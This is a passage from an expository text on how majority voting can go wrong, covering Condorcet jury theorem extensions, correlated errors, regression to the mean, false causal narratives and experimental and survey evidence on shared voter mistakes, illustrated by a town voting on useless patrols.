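To deal with such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann replace both premises of Condorcet's theorem. They assume that votes are independent given the problem, which they define as the correct answer and every common cause of the votes. They also define competence separately for each problem. Competence may fall below one half on some problems, but it must be at least as likely to exceed one half by any given amount as to fall short by that amount. From these assumptions they prove that larger groups are never less reliable than smaller ones. As a group grows, the probability that its majority is right approaches the probability that competence on the problem exceeds one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

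All voters are equally competent in that theorem, but the same reasoning gives a limit for an electorate with committed supporters. In a very large electorate, the probability of rejecting a useless policy is

P(e < t) + ½P(e = t)

where t is the threshold that the mistaken share has to exceed for the policy to win. Committed supporters lower t, so they turn some questions on which most conditional voters are right into questions that the electorate gets wrong. If the mistaken share were 0.45 on another fifth of the questions, a large electorate without a committed bloc would still go wrong on only 30% of them, but one with the bloc would go wrong on half.

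The condition on competence is needed because larger groups can otherwise do worse. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine voters who each have a 99% chance of being right on half of all problems and a 49% chance on the other half. Each voter is right 74% of the time overall. A small group is right about three quarters of the time, because on the difficult problems it is only slightly worse than a coin toss. A huge group almost always gets those problems wrong, so it is right only about half the time.

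Something similar could happen in the town if its residents became better informed. Suppose the mistaken share fell from 0.55 to 0.40 on the misleading questions and from 0.20 to 0.05 on the rest. Groups of five would go wrong on about 17% of questions instead of 35%. A large electorate would still go wrong on 30%, because 0.40 is above the threshold of 0.375. Between these sizes, the error rate would now rise as the group grew, to about 20% with 101 voters and 28% with 1,001. Dietrich and Spiekermann take their theorem to show that education matters for the quality of democratic decisions, since it raises the limit on what a large group can achieve. That seems right, but in a large electorate better knowledge changes decisions only on questions where it moves the mistaken share across the threshold.

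A stricter version of this problem arises when voters all rely on the same evidence and nothing else. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider a court in which the defendant's guilt or innocence affects the evidence, and only the evidence affects the votes. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct verdict converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Adding jurors makes the jury better at working out what the evidence suggests, but if an innocent defendant looks just like the murderer on a security camera, no number of jurors can tell the two apart by watching the recording. Dietrich and List also show that, depending on the standard of reasonable doubt, even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt. So if every resident of the town relies on the same report on the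 patrols, the vote cannot be more reliable than the report.

Krishna Ladha reached a related result in 1993 without modelling any causes. He assumed only that voters are interchangeable, so that the probability of any pattern of right and wrong votes depends on how many voters are right and not on which ones. Such voters behave, by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, as if a level of competence were first drawn at random and everyone then voted independently at that level. The conditional voters above fit this description, since their competence is either 0.45 or 0.80, depending on the question. Ladha proved that a majority is more reliable than a single voter for certain distributions of competence, for example when competence is always above one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann note an exception, since a majority can't improve on voters who are always right, and extend the result to any distribution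 that meets their own condition on competence.

### When correlation does no harm

Correlation between voters' errors limits a large electorate's reliability only if the correlation persists as the electorate grows. Suppose a country of a million voters consists of 10,000 villages, and the hundred voters in each village always vote alike. Neighbours' errors are perfectly correlated, but two randomly chosen voters come from the same village only about once in 10,000 times. The country is as reliable as an electorate of 10,000 independent voters. If each of those voters has a 0.51 chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and adding villages would bring that figure closer to 100%. If the country instead had about a hundred villages however large its population, the majority would be right only about 58% of the time.

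Whether errors cancel in this example depends on the average covariance between pairs of voters, which measures how strongly their votes move together. Ladha proved in 1992 that the conclusion of Condorcet's theorem still holds if this average is small enough. Pivato generalises this to decisions with more than two options and to many voting rules besides majority rule. He shows that a large electorate almost certainly finds the right answer if the average covariance shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Social networks can meet this condition if people aren't too densely connected. Deliberation in which people repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of others can also meet it, if nobody has too much influence.

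But Pivato also requires that voters' expected votes favour the correct answer. His theorem shows that a large electorate can settle on the answer its members lean towards even when their votes are correlated, and the theorem doesn't help if they lean the wrong way. In the town with a mistaken share of 0.45, the average covariance is zero, but the expected vote is 56% in favour of the patrols. In the example of the misleading questions, the covariance between any two conditional voters is about 0.026 however large the electorate, so the theorem doesn't apply.

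A lasting correlation does not always do damage, either. In a classic model that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose the leader is right on 70% of questions and voters' own judgments are right 60% of the time. If voters copy the leader 30% of the time, 72% of votes are correct when the leader is right, but only 42% when the leader is wrong. A large electorate is then right on exactly the questions that the leader gets right. Without the leader it would almost always be right, so the leader makes the majority less reliable despite being better informed than the average voter. If voters copied the leader only 10% of the time, 54% of votes would be correct even when the leader was wrong, and the majority would still almost always be right. Errors are correlated in both cases, but only the stronger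 influence can push the share of correct votes below one half.

For this reason, voters' competence and the correlation between their votes aren't enough to predict how often the majority will be right. Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that electorates with the same competence and the same correlation between pairs of voters can differ greatly in majority accuracy, according to the review of earlier work in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026). For example, suppose all voters in one electorate have a competence of 0.64 on 70% of questions and 0.36 on the rest, while all voters in another have a competence of 0.51 on about 89% of questions and 0.91 on the rest. In both electorates, average competence is about 0.56 and the correlation between two voters' results is about 0.07. With enough voters, the majority is right on 70% of questions in the first electorate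 and on practically all of them in the second.

Committed people can also create correlation by influencing others. In Braha and de Aguiar's model, a few leaders never change their minds, and everyone else starts with no reliable information. At each step, a randomly chosen voter consults another person, who may be a leader, and either adopts that person's view or takes the opposite one. Suppose three leaders favour the correct option and two the wrong one. If voters listened only to the leaders, each would have a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, and a large majority would be almost certain to be right. If they also copy one another, early swings of opinion spread and reinforce themselves. When voters always adopt the view of the person they consult, a single voter in a large, fully mixed electorate is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only about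 69% of the time. In the simulations, networks dominated by a few highly connected people also produce stronger correlations and less accurate majorities than networks in which people mostly consult their neighbours.

The committed supporters of the patrols might therefore add more than their own votes, because they could also raise the mistaken share by persuading their neighbours. The support formula leaves out this influence because it treats m and e as separate numbers, so it probably understates the effect of a persuasive bloc.

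Negative correlation, in which one person's error makes another's less likely, usually improves a majority's accuracy. But it may not be enough when some voters are committed. Suppose half of the conditional voters read one newspaper and half read another, and one of the papers is always wrong when the other is right. If nobody were committed, the two groups of readers would tie, and a few independent, well-informed voters could decide the result. But if a fifth of the electorate is committed to the patrols, the mistaken readers bring support to 60%, and the patrols win even though the errors among conditional voters offset each other.

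### An experiment with misleading questions

These calculations assume that people vote on their own judgments and don't notice when those judgments are unreliable. Morton, Piovesan and Tyran (2019), in *The dark side of the vote*, tested how groups behave under these conditions. They recruited 291 students at the University of Copenhagen and gave them 30 quiz questions, each with two possible answers. People tend to get most of the questions right, but on some, earlier studies had found that most people make the same mistake.

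In the main part of the experiment, the students voted in anonymous groups of five, which changed with every question. Each member earned 10 Danish kroner whenever the majority was right, regardless of their own vote, so nobody had a reason to want the wrong answer to win. The students couldn't communicate, and they learned the correct answers only after the last question.

Morton and colleagues measured the difficulty of each question in a separate session, in which 25 students answered alone for pay. They called a question easy if at least 60% of these students got it right, misleading if no more than 40% did, and hard if the share was in between. There were 15 easy questions, 7 hard ones and 8 misleading ones.

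If each of five voters is right independently with probability p, the probability that at least three are right is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances that exactly five, four and three of the five members are right. At a competence of 0.40, they add up to 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230, or about 0.32, so the group is less likely to be right than a single member. The loss is already noticeable in a group of five, though the group is too small for error to be certain.

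The table gives the percentages of correct answers. In two versions of the experiment, students received information about earlier voters before confirming their votes.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual votes, no information | 76% | 50% | 36% |
| Group decisions, no information | 87% | 53% | 28% |
| Group decisions, told what others chose | 97% | 41% | 8% |
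| Group decisions, told how often others were right | 90% | 50% | 29% |

When participants had no information about others, voting raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on easy questions and lowered it by 8 on misleading ones. The loss is close to what the formula implies for a competence of 0.36, which is a fall in accuracy from 36% to 25%. The observed loss is slightly weak evidence on its own, because it comes from 152 group decisions and is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The evidence for the gain on easy questions is much stronger.

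Telling people what others had chosen also reduced the share of correct group decisions on misleading questions, from 28% to 8%. Students changed their answers more often when they saw the earlier votes, and on these questions only a quarter of the changes were to the correct answer. Students whose wrong answers were supported by the earlier votes also became more certain of them. On easy questions, the same information helped, and 97% of changes were to the correct answer. Across all 30 questions, groups with this information were right 60% of the time, compared with 63% for groups without it, even though the quiz had almost twice as many easy questions as misleading ones.

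This version of the experiment combines two problems that are separate in theory. In the first version, the students already shared a bias on the misleading questions, but their votes on any given question were independent. The earlier votes then became a common influence on the students, exposing them to the same bias again as if it were new evidence. An opinion poll showing a majority for useless patrols could plausibly have the same effect.

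Telling students how often earlier voters had been right made almost no difference in the experiment. Groups with this information were right on 29% of misleading questions, compared with 28% for groups without it. The information should have helped, because a student who learns that only 36% of similar people answered a question correctly can infer that their own answer is probably wrong and switch. If five voters with a competence of 0.40 all did this, their group would be right 68% of the time instead of 32%. The argument that competence below one half cannot last relies on voters switching in this way.

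The information helped a little. Students who received it became less certain of their answers to misleading questions, and 63% of those who switched moved to the correct answer, compared with 46% of those who switched without it. But few people switched. Morton and colleagues suggest that learning from other people's failures is harder than following a majority, because people must first conclude that they are probably making the same mistake. Overconfidence may also explain why so few switched. In the session where students answered alone, they guessed on average that they had got 67% of the questions right, but they had actually got 60%. Someone who believes they are better than average can accept that most people were wrong and still see no reason to change their own vote.

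## How a policy with no effect comes to look effective

Morton and colleagues chose quiz questions that they already knew would mislead most people. Nobody chooses the question in a town's vote on patrols that way, and the support formula doesn't explain why as many as 45% of the conditional voters would think that useless patrols prevent burglary. These voters could form that belief from accurate crime figures.

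### Patrols that start in a bad year

Suppose the town's crime index averages 100 and varies at random with a standard deviation of 10, and one year's figure has no bearing on the next. The council hires patrols whenever the index passes 115, which happens about once in 15 years. In those years the index averages

100 + 10 × φ(1.5)/(1 − Φ(1.5)) ≈ 119

where φ(1.5) is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.5 and Φ(1.5) is, as before, the probability of a value below 1.5. The following year's index is unrelated to the spike and averages 100. Crime therefore falls by about 16% after the patrols start, although they do nothing.

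Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The index passes 115 only in years of unusually bad luck, and the next year is rarely as unlucky.

The fall is also very regular, with a probability of (1 + Φ(1.5))/2, or about 97%, that the index is lower in the year after a spike. If ten towns hired patrols in this way, crime would fall in all ten about 71% of the time. Collecting more before-and-after comparisons would only make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. They would do better to look at the year before the spike, because it also averages 100.

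If half of each year's deviation carried over into the next, the index would fall more slowly, from 119 to about 110, then 105, then 102. That could be even more persuasive, since the decline would look like the effect of a policy that takes time to work.

The patrols can win even if residents credit them with only part of the fall in crime. If a 16% fall is worth £50 to a household, residents who credit the patrols with 28% of it will value them at £14, the average estimate that produced the earlier mistaken share of 45%. With the same spread of estimates and a fifth of the electorate committed, crediting the patrols with about 8% of the fall would be enough for them to win.

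The direction of the error depends on when the town acts. If the council hired patrols only when the index dropped below 85, perhaps because quiet years left money to spare, the index would average 81 in those years and rise by 24% afterwards, so useless patrols would appear to increase crime. Regression to the mean more often makes useless remedies look effective, because people usually look for a remedy when things are bad. It explains the vote to renew a policy better than the vote to introduce it, unless voters have seen crime fall in a neighbouring town that adopted the policy first.

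Residents need to know how far crime falls after a spike when there are no patrols. Psychologists have studied how well people use this kind of information. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes an experiment by Barberia and colleagues in which most patients recovered, and a drug made no difference to their chances. Psychologists call the mistaken belief that the drug worked a causal illusion. The illusion was weaker among participants whose training had encouraged them to look at untreated patients. These participants also gave the drug to fewer patients, which may have let them see more recoveries without it. Residents of a town that hires patrols after every spike never see how far crime falls without them.

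Every resident sees the same published index, so it is a common cause of their errors. But people can draw different conclusions from the same figures. *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* (Blanco, Gómez-Fortes and Matute, 2018) reports experiments in Spain and the United Kingdom in which all participants received the same information about city indicators under left-wing and right-wing governments. Left-wing participants formed the illusion that the left-wing party had been more successful, and right-wing participants tended to show the opposite pattern.

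If residents judge the patrols in this partisan way, the mistaken share will be smaller but may still be large enough for a majority. Suppose half of the conditional voters support the party that introduced the patrols. If 70% of that half and 10% of the other half credit the patrols with the fall, the mistaken share is 40%. If a fifth of the electorate is committed to the patrols, they win with 52% of the vote.

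### Why useless reforms cluster in crises

The council in this example follows a fixed rule, but a politician who understands regression to the mean could exploit it. *Placebo Reforms* (Spiegler, 2013) models policymakers who want credit from a public that attributes all change since the latest reform to that reform. A policymaker who does nothing gets neither credit nor blame.

In a 2011 draft of the article, Spiegler compares this to a patient who sees a doctor after feeling worse, takes antibiotics for what may be a viral infection, and gets better. Because people tend to see a doctor when they feel worst, many would have improved anyway. He calls the apparent benefit a "statistical Placebo effect", as opposed to a physiological one.

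The public's rule treats action and inaction differently. In the lecture slides *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution*, Spiegler (2017) supports this by quoting the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who observe that patients naturally credit an injection for their recovery but do not credit a doctor who did nothing.

In the model, each policymaker has one chance to act and knows that successors will face the same choice. A policymaker who acts gets the credit or blame for every change in the index until a successor intervenes. For one who cares mainly about lasting reputation, the payoff from acting is therefore roughly the index's level at that next intervention minus its level now.

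The slides give a version in which no intervention has any effect. The index rises by a constant amount, μ, each year, and a temporary random shock, ε, moves it above or below this trend. Spiegler proves that policymakers act only if the shock is below a fixed cutoff, ε*. If there is one kind of intervention and policymakers care only about lasting reputation, the cutoff satisfies

μ = E[max(ε* − ε, 0)]

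The right-hand side is the average amount by which a shock falls short of the cutoff, counting shocks above the cutoff as zero.

Suppose a public safety index, where higher scores are better, rises by 1 point a year, and each year's shock is equally likely to be anywhere between −25 and 25. The cutoff is then −15, so policymakers act in one year out of five. The average shock is −20 in the years they act and zero in the years that follow. The index therefore rises by about 21 points in the year after a useless reform, of which 20 are recovery from the shock and 1 is the trend.

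The policymaker doesn't keep all of this credit, because the next reform also comes in a bad year. On average it comes five years later, when the index has gained 5 points from the trend and the shock is again about −20. A policymaker who acts at a shock of −15 can expect to gain 5 points from the trend but lose 5 because the next reform comes at a shock of about −20, so there is no net credit to expect from acting. One who acts in an average year can expect blame for a 15-point decline.

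A policymaker who cared only about next year's index would act whenever the current shock was below 1, which happens in 52% of years. The average shock at the time of action would be −12, and the index would rise by 13 points the next year instead of 21. In this example, concern for lasting reputation makes useless reforms rarer but makes each one look better at first.

The same rule can deter useful reforms. Spiegler imagines a new chief of police who believes a reform would reduce crime in the long run, but that crime might rise temporarily first. The chief could get the blame for the rise, and a successor could get the credit for the improvement.

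Spiegler assumes the public's rule and doesn't test it. He acknowledges that the rule is less plausible when doing nothing makes a crisis worse, since a public that understood this would blame inaction. The model has no voters with different aims, so it cannot produce a majority by itself. But it suggests that even politicians who know a policy is useless have a reason to propose it just when it is most likely to look effective.

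### False causal stories

Voters may believe a policy works even when the outcome has never improved after its adoption. Someone who believes that tariffs reduce imports, and that lower imports mean more manufacturing jobs, will probably conclude that tariffs create jobs. Tariffs may reduce imports, and employment may be higher when imports are low. But Eliaz and Spiegler (2020) argue in *A Model of Competing Narratives* that people can draw false conclusions by treating such correlations as causal. In their example, technological change drives both imports and employment, so reducing imports has no effect on employment.

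Suppose a new technology arrives in half of all years, making foreign goods cheaper and replacing factory workers. Employment is strong in 20% of the years when it arrives and in 80% of the others. Without a tariff, imports are high in 90% of the years with new technology and in 40% of the others. A tariff lowers both import figures by 30 percentage points but has no effect on employment. If tariffs are in force half the time, regardless of technology, employment is strong in 35% of high-import years and 65% of low-import years.

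A voter who believes the false causal story estimates the effect of a tariff by combining these correlations:

P(strong employment | tariff) = P(high imports | tariff) × 0.35 + P(low imports | tariff) × 0.65

| | With a tariff | Without a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Years with high imports | 35% | 65% |
| Years with strong employment, according to the false story | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Years with strong employment in fact | 50% | 50% |

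The voter therefore thinks that a tariff raises the chance of strong employment by 9 percentage points, even though every figure in the calculation is accurate. The voter could find the mistake by comparing employment in years with and without tariffs, but the story draws attention to imports instead.

A false story of this kind can also fit the record of a long-standing policy. If tariffs were in force 90% of the time in this example, a believer would expect strong employment in 51% of years with a tariff and 41% of years without one. The first figure is very close to the true 50%, so experience under the tariff would seem to confirm the story. The second figure is badly wrong, but believers would have few years without a tariff in which to check it. Eliaz and Spiegler show that simple causal chains in general can mislead people about the effect of changing a policy while still giving them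 an accurate view of its usual results.

In their model of public opinion, policy has no effect on the outcome, and people dislike departing from the policy they would otherwise prefer. They assume that people choose the combination of story and policy that gives them the most hope, because one person has so little influence on policy that being wrong does them almost no harm. With a wide enough range of stories, two policies remain popular, one on each side of the policy people would choose if they knew the truth. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that no story in the model, including the true one, can remain the only popular one.

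False stories may not produce a shared bias, because the votes of people who believe equally popular stories favouring opposite policies could cancel out. A useless policy gains from false stories only if more people believe the stories in its favour than the stories against it.

### Experiments with true patterns and false stories

Some false stories seem easier to believe than others. Kendall and Charles (2022), in *Causal Narratives*, showed participants a small table of past results and asked them how often to choose blue instead of green. In the version with 502 participants, half of each colour's results were high and half were low, so the choice had no effect. Choosing either colour more than half the time reduced a participant's expected earnings.

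The table also contained a symbol. In one set of results, a triangle appeared only when the colour was blue and the payoff was high. Some participants then read advice to choose blue more often because triangles appear only with blue and the payoff is always high when there is a triangle. Both of these facts were true. Anyone who took them to mean that blue causes triangles and triangles cause high payoffs would think that blue had a two in three chance of a high payoff and green a one in three chance, and would choose blue 75% of the time.

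Other participants read advice based on a different true fact, that blue always had a low payoff when no triangle appeared. The advice therefore recommended green as a way to get a high payoff even without a triangle.

On average, each story moved choices by about 10 percentage points in the direction it recommended, which is less than the theory predicts. The advice for blue still had an effect when participants could also see a summary of the true results and a recommendation to choose each colour half the time, but the summary largely removed the effect of the advice for green. The effect of the advice for blue remained among the 51% of participants who had ignored similar advice when it contradicted the data, so it was probably not due to people doing whatever they were told.

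Participants who saw both stories tended to choose something in between, as if they had averaged the recommendations. This is evidence against Eliaz and Spiegler's assumption that people adopt only the more hopeful story. But the advice for blue was more persuasive when it was shown alongside the truth, so the errors did not simply cancel out.

Participants also invented false stories without prompting. Kendall and Charles asked another 201 people to study the results and write advice for others. If they passed a person's advice on, they paid that person according to how many readers found it helpful. For the results with the informative triangle, 37% of participants correctly advised that the colour made no difference, while 36.5% wrote that it did (26% favoured blue and 10.5% favoured green). Most of the rest gave no usable recommendation. When the symbol was unrelated to the colour and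 the payoff, only 24.5% thought that the colour mattered.

These participants had complete data and no political loyalties to defend, yet their errors favoured one colour. Among those who gave usable advice, about 35% recommended blue. If they were conditional voters and blue were a costly policy, 35% support among them would fall just short of the 37.5% needed for a majority with 20% of the electorate already committed to the policy, but would be more than enough with 30% committed. The experiment wasn't a vote, so this comparison only illustrates the size of the error.

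False stories can spread without any intention to mislead. Most participants who wrote advice followed it themselves, and those who wrote that blue leads to triangles and triangles to high payoffs were on average more certain of their choices than those who gave correct advice. When Kendall and Charles passed some of the advice on to 401 new participants, those who read this false story chose blue more often than those who read correct advice, and the two groups rated the advice they read about equally helpful.

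### Coalitions behind one false story

People with different reasons for liking a policy can also unite behind the same false story. Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2025), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, model political platforms that consist of a policy, a coalition of social groups and a causal story. The support that a group gives to its coalition's platform is

belief that the outcome will be good × the group's own liking for the policy

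Everyone in the coalition gets the same belief from the story, but some groups like the policy more than others. The platform with the most total support wins.

In one example, a hawkish policy sometimes achieves national security and a dovish policy never does. The Right opposes the dovish policy, and both factions of the Left oppose the hawkish one. The Centre accepts either but prefers the dovish policy because it requires fewer sacrifices. The political labels are only illustrative, and another example has the opposite slant.

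Suppose the Right's liking for the hawkish policy is 2 and the Centre's is 1. For the dovish policy, the Centre's liking is 4 and each Left faction's is 1. In equilibrium, the hawkish policy prevails half the time, supported by the Right and the Centre. The dovish policy prevails the other half, and that time is divided equally between the Centre governing alone and the Centre governing with each faction of the Left.

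When the Centre governs with one faction, the coalition's story is that security is good when the other faction is out of power. The correlation is real, because the hawkish policy is in force 60% of the time when that faction is out of power and never when it is in power. If q is the probability that the hawkish policy achieves security, members of the coalition think their chance of achieving security is 0.6q, although it is actually zero. Their total support is 0.6q × (4 + 1), or 3q. The hawkish coalition, whose beliefs are true, has the same total support: q × (2 + 1), or 3q.

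This resembles the coalition in the patrol vote, since people with different attitudes to a policy support it together and a shared false belief adds to its support. But committed votes in the support formula don't depend on belief, whereas belief multiplies attitude in the model of Eliaz and colleagues. Even the keenest group in their model therefore gives no support if it thinks the policy has no chance of success, and halving everyone's belief would halve the platform's support. In the original town of 100, halving the mistaken share from 45% to 22.5% reduces the vote for the patrols only from 56 to 38, because the 20 committed votes remain.

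The dovish policy in their example also differs from the policy in the patrol vote, because choosing it makes a real difference to security. The false story hides that difference by crediting the exclusion of a rival group. Their model therefore supports the idea that a shared false belief can hold a mixed coalition together, but it doesn't derive a majority of committed and mistaken voters for a policy that does nothing.

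### Overlooking how people react

Another common mistake is to judge a policy as if everyone would keep behaving as they did before. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, tested this with students at Berkeley and Brown. The students played a game in pairs, each choosing whether to cooperate or defect. They could play it with or without a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The table gives a player's own payoff.

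| Choices | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 9 | 8 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | 3 | 2 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 11 | 7 |
| Both defect | 5 | 1 |

The tax lowers every payoff in the table, so it looks like a bad idea if nobody changes their behaviour. But without it, each player does better by defecting whatever the partner does, and both end up with 5 points. With the tax, each does better by cooperating, and both get 8. For each player, the tax itself subtracts 4 points from the original 5, the player's own switch to cooperation adds 1, and the partner's switch adds 6.

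Of the 768 students in the main experiment, 528 voted on which game to play, and a computer assigned the game to the others. Most students had played five rounds without the tax before voting, while some had started with it. Among the voters, 53.6% chose the game without the tax. Yet students who then played that game earned an average of 5.91 points a round, compared with 7.66 in the game with the tax.

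Their beliefs explain much of this. A student who intends to make the better choice in each game should prefer the tax only if it raises other people's cooperation by more than 50 percentage points. Voters who had started without the tax expected, on average, a difference of 35 points, but the actual difference was 76. Those who expected the smallest change were the most likely to vote against the tax.

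A dislike of change, or of the word "tax", can't explain the result. One group of students started with the taxed game, and their instructions called the difference between the games a subsidy instead of a tax. Half of them still voted for the worse game.

To test whether the beliefs caused the votes, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a further experiment with 192 students. They fixed each student's own choices in advance, so that only beliefs about others mattered, and showed everyone true figures from earlier groups. Half of the students saw groups in which 50% had cooperated in both games. The other half saw groups in which 17% had cooperated without the tax and 83% with it. The average difference students expected between the games was 20 points with the first set of figures and 36 with the second. The choice of which true figures to show was enough to create or remove a majority for the worse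 game, which received 76% of the vote with the first set and about 42% with the second.

The tax in these experiments had a beneficial effect, which voters underestimated. The results therefore show that people can share a misjudgement about causes and vote accordingly, not that they will support a policy with no effect. The experiments also included no committed supporters.

But the same mistake could make a useless policy look effective if people's reactions cancelled out its direct benefit. Dal Bó and colleagues mention new roads, which may relieve congestion less than voters expect because they encourage more people to drive. Similarly, patrols might prevent ten burglaries on the streets they guard while burglars commit ten more elsewhere. The total would be unchanged, but residents who expected only five of the burglaries to move elsewhere would think the patrols had prevented the other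 five.

Experience reduced the error in the experiment but did not eliminate it. When 120 students voted before each of five rounds, the share choosing the worse game fell from 50.8% in the first vote to 28.3% in the last. Of those who still chose the worse game in the last vote, 74% had also played the better one, and most of them had seen cooperation differ enough between the two games to make the tax worthwhile.

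## What surveys show about mistaken beliefs and support for real policies

The students in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiments voted based on a shared mistake, but they were playing a game with known payoffs. To apply the support formula to a real policy, we need to know whether the policy works, what share of conditional voters wrongly believe that it does (e), and what share of the electorate would back it anyway (m). We can learn much more from surveys about beliefs than about m, because m depends on what people would do if they stopped believing that the policy works.

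### Where economists and the public disagree

The best-known evidence that voters' errors lean in one direction comes from a 1996 survey of 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates. Caplan compared the two groups' answers to 37 questions about the economy. Eighteen of the questions each gave a possible reason the economy was not doing better, which people rated from 0 (not a reason at all) to 2 (a major reason). The public gave excessive spending on foreign aid an average rating of 1.53, while economists gave it 0.14. People answering at random would average about 1, so guesswork alone can't explain the public's answer.

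Economists could be wrong themselves, since they tend to have high incomes and secure jobs, and critics suspect them of an ideological preference for free markets. Caplan therefore controlled for income, job security, education, party, ideology and other traits, and checked whether economists still answered differently. The difference was statistically significant on 31 of the 37 questions, when chance alone would produce about two such results. The table gives the gap between the two groups' average ratings before and after these controls.

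| Proposed reason for the economy's problems | Gap before controls | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Top executives earn too much | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Taxes are too high | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The controls account for more than half of the disagreement about taxes but only about a fifth of the disagreement about foreign aid. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the public tends to call every problem a major one, since economists gave significantly lower ratings to 15 of the 18 reasons. But the groups also disagreed when they had to choose between two explanations. After controls, 71% of the public rejected supply and demand as the explanation for a recent rise in petrol prices, while 85% of economists accepted it.

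Caplan's controls can remove only the biases that economists share with non-economists of similar income and politics. If economists all learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, it would still contribute to the gap between their answers and the public's, and a survey of 250 of them would be no more reliable than the panel of economists that Dietrich and Spiekermann imagined in late 2007. The survey is therefore strong evidence that the public shares beliefs that economists reject, but the evidence that the public is wrong is stronger on some questions than on others. The public's answer about foreign aid is hard to defend because aid is a small part of the federal budget, while the question of whether executives earn too much is partly about fairness.

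Voters hold these beliefs too. With other traits held constant, registered voters differed significantly from everyone else on only one of the 37 questions. But we can't determine e from the answers, because few of the questions ask whether a particular policy works, and someone may call immigration a major problem without supporting any measure against it.

### Guesses that do not split evenly

More recent surveys come closer to asking about a policy. For *The Folk Economics of Housing*, Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija (2025) asked residents of American cities and suburbs what would happen to prices and rents if their region gained a lot of new housing, usually 10% more over five years. Only between a quarter and a third predicted that prices or rents would fall, and between a third and a half predicted a rise. The research that Elmendorf and colleagues review suggests that more housing lowers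 prices and rents. For example, one study estimated that rents in Auckland, New Zealand, were 20–30% lower than they would have been if the city had not allowed denser building across its area.

Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the mistake, because homeowners and renters made similar predictions, and more than half of the homeowners said they wanted lower prices. Respondents didn't misunderstand supply and demand in general, either. Between 50% and 60% gave the conventional answer about how free trade affects consumer prices, how better fertiliser affects grain prices, and how a training scheme affects plumbers' wages.

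Most people had apparently given the housing question little thought. Those who took more than one of the surveys were barely more consistent in their predictions than if they had guessed blindly each time. Their errors seem random, as the miracle of aggregation requires, but random answers don't always produce an even vote. Someone who picks blindly between "lower", "higher" and "no change" has a one in three chance of being right. If such people voted for new housing only when they expected it to reduce prices, two thirds of them would vote against it.

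The error in this case makes a policy that works look useless, but guessing could also increase support for a policy that has no effect. If a survey question has more answer options in which the policy brings a worthwhile benefit than options in which it brings none, people who guess will tend to favour the policy.

It isn't clear, though, that people vote based on these predictions. Even among people with a reason to want lower prices, the correlation between predictions and support for new development was between about 0 and 0.2. At 0.2, predictions account for only 4% of the variation in support, so knowing accurately what people believe about housing supply would help little in predicting how they would vote on it. Respondents were much more consistent in blaming developers and landlords for high prices. In a related survey by the same researchers, more than 85% supported rent control.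 In another survey, only 2% of economists agreed that capping rents in large apartment buildings would make middle-income Americans better off, and 74% disagreed.

### How many voters care what a policy does

Polls on California ballot propositions suggest that beliefs about a policy's effects influence support for it. Kendall and Matsusaka (2025), in *The Common Good and Voter Polarization*, analysed polls taken before votes on 168 propositions between 1986 and 2020. They modelled each proposition's appeal as the sum of two parts, rather than asking people about their motives. One part depends on ideology, and anything that raises it for the left lowers it for the right. The other is a common payoff, good or bad for everyone, about which each voter has imperfect information. If voters of all ideologies favour a proposition more than their ideologies predict, Kendall and Matsusaka take this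 as a sign that voters have received good news about the common payoff.

Broad support could also arise because the existing law is so extreme that almost everyone would prefer the proposed change. Kendall and Matsusaka distinguish the two explanations by assuming that the dividing line between supporters and opponents is more likely to fall near the centre of opinion than at an extreme. They estimate that 74% of voters put significant weight on the common payoff, and calculate that 13% of the propositions would have had the opposite result if nobody had cared about it.

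The other 26%, who vote on ideology alone, support some propositions and oppose others. They may not all be committed supporters of a particular policy, and m includes only people who would support that policy. Some of the 74% would also support a useless policy, because they care about the common payoff but have ideological reasons that outweigh it.

Kendall and Matsusaka acknowledge that the common payoff in this model is the one voters perceive. If a false report convinced people of every ideology that a proposition would reduce crime, support would rise across the spectrum, just as it would after a true report. The study is therefore good evidence that many voters respond to what they think a policy does, but it doesn't test whether those beliefs are correct.

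Caplan argues that caring about society can make a shared error more damaging. Suppose voters wrongly blame high prices on greed, and price controls would do harm. Some selfish voters who profit from high prices would oppose controls despite sharing the mistake, but if voters cared only about society, the mistake would push all of them towards controls. In the support formula, a policy loses some potential opponents when the people it would hurt stop voting on their own losses.

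### What better-informed people would want

If all the conditional voters learned that a policy was useless, its support would fall from m + (1 − m)e to m. A good estimate of informed opinion would therefore include both numbers. Political scientists such as Althaus have tried to estimate informed opinion from ordinary surveys. They measure respondents' political knowledge, compare the opinions of more and less knowledgeable people with similar backgrounds, and calculate what the whole public would say if everyone answered like the well-informed people who resemble them.

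For example, suppose that half the residents of the town with the useless patrols own their homes and half rent, and that "well informed" means knowing the patrols don't work.

| | Well-informed share | Support among the well informed | Support among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners | 60% | 25% | 75% |
| Renters | 20% | 15% | 80% |

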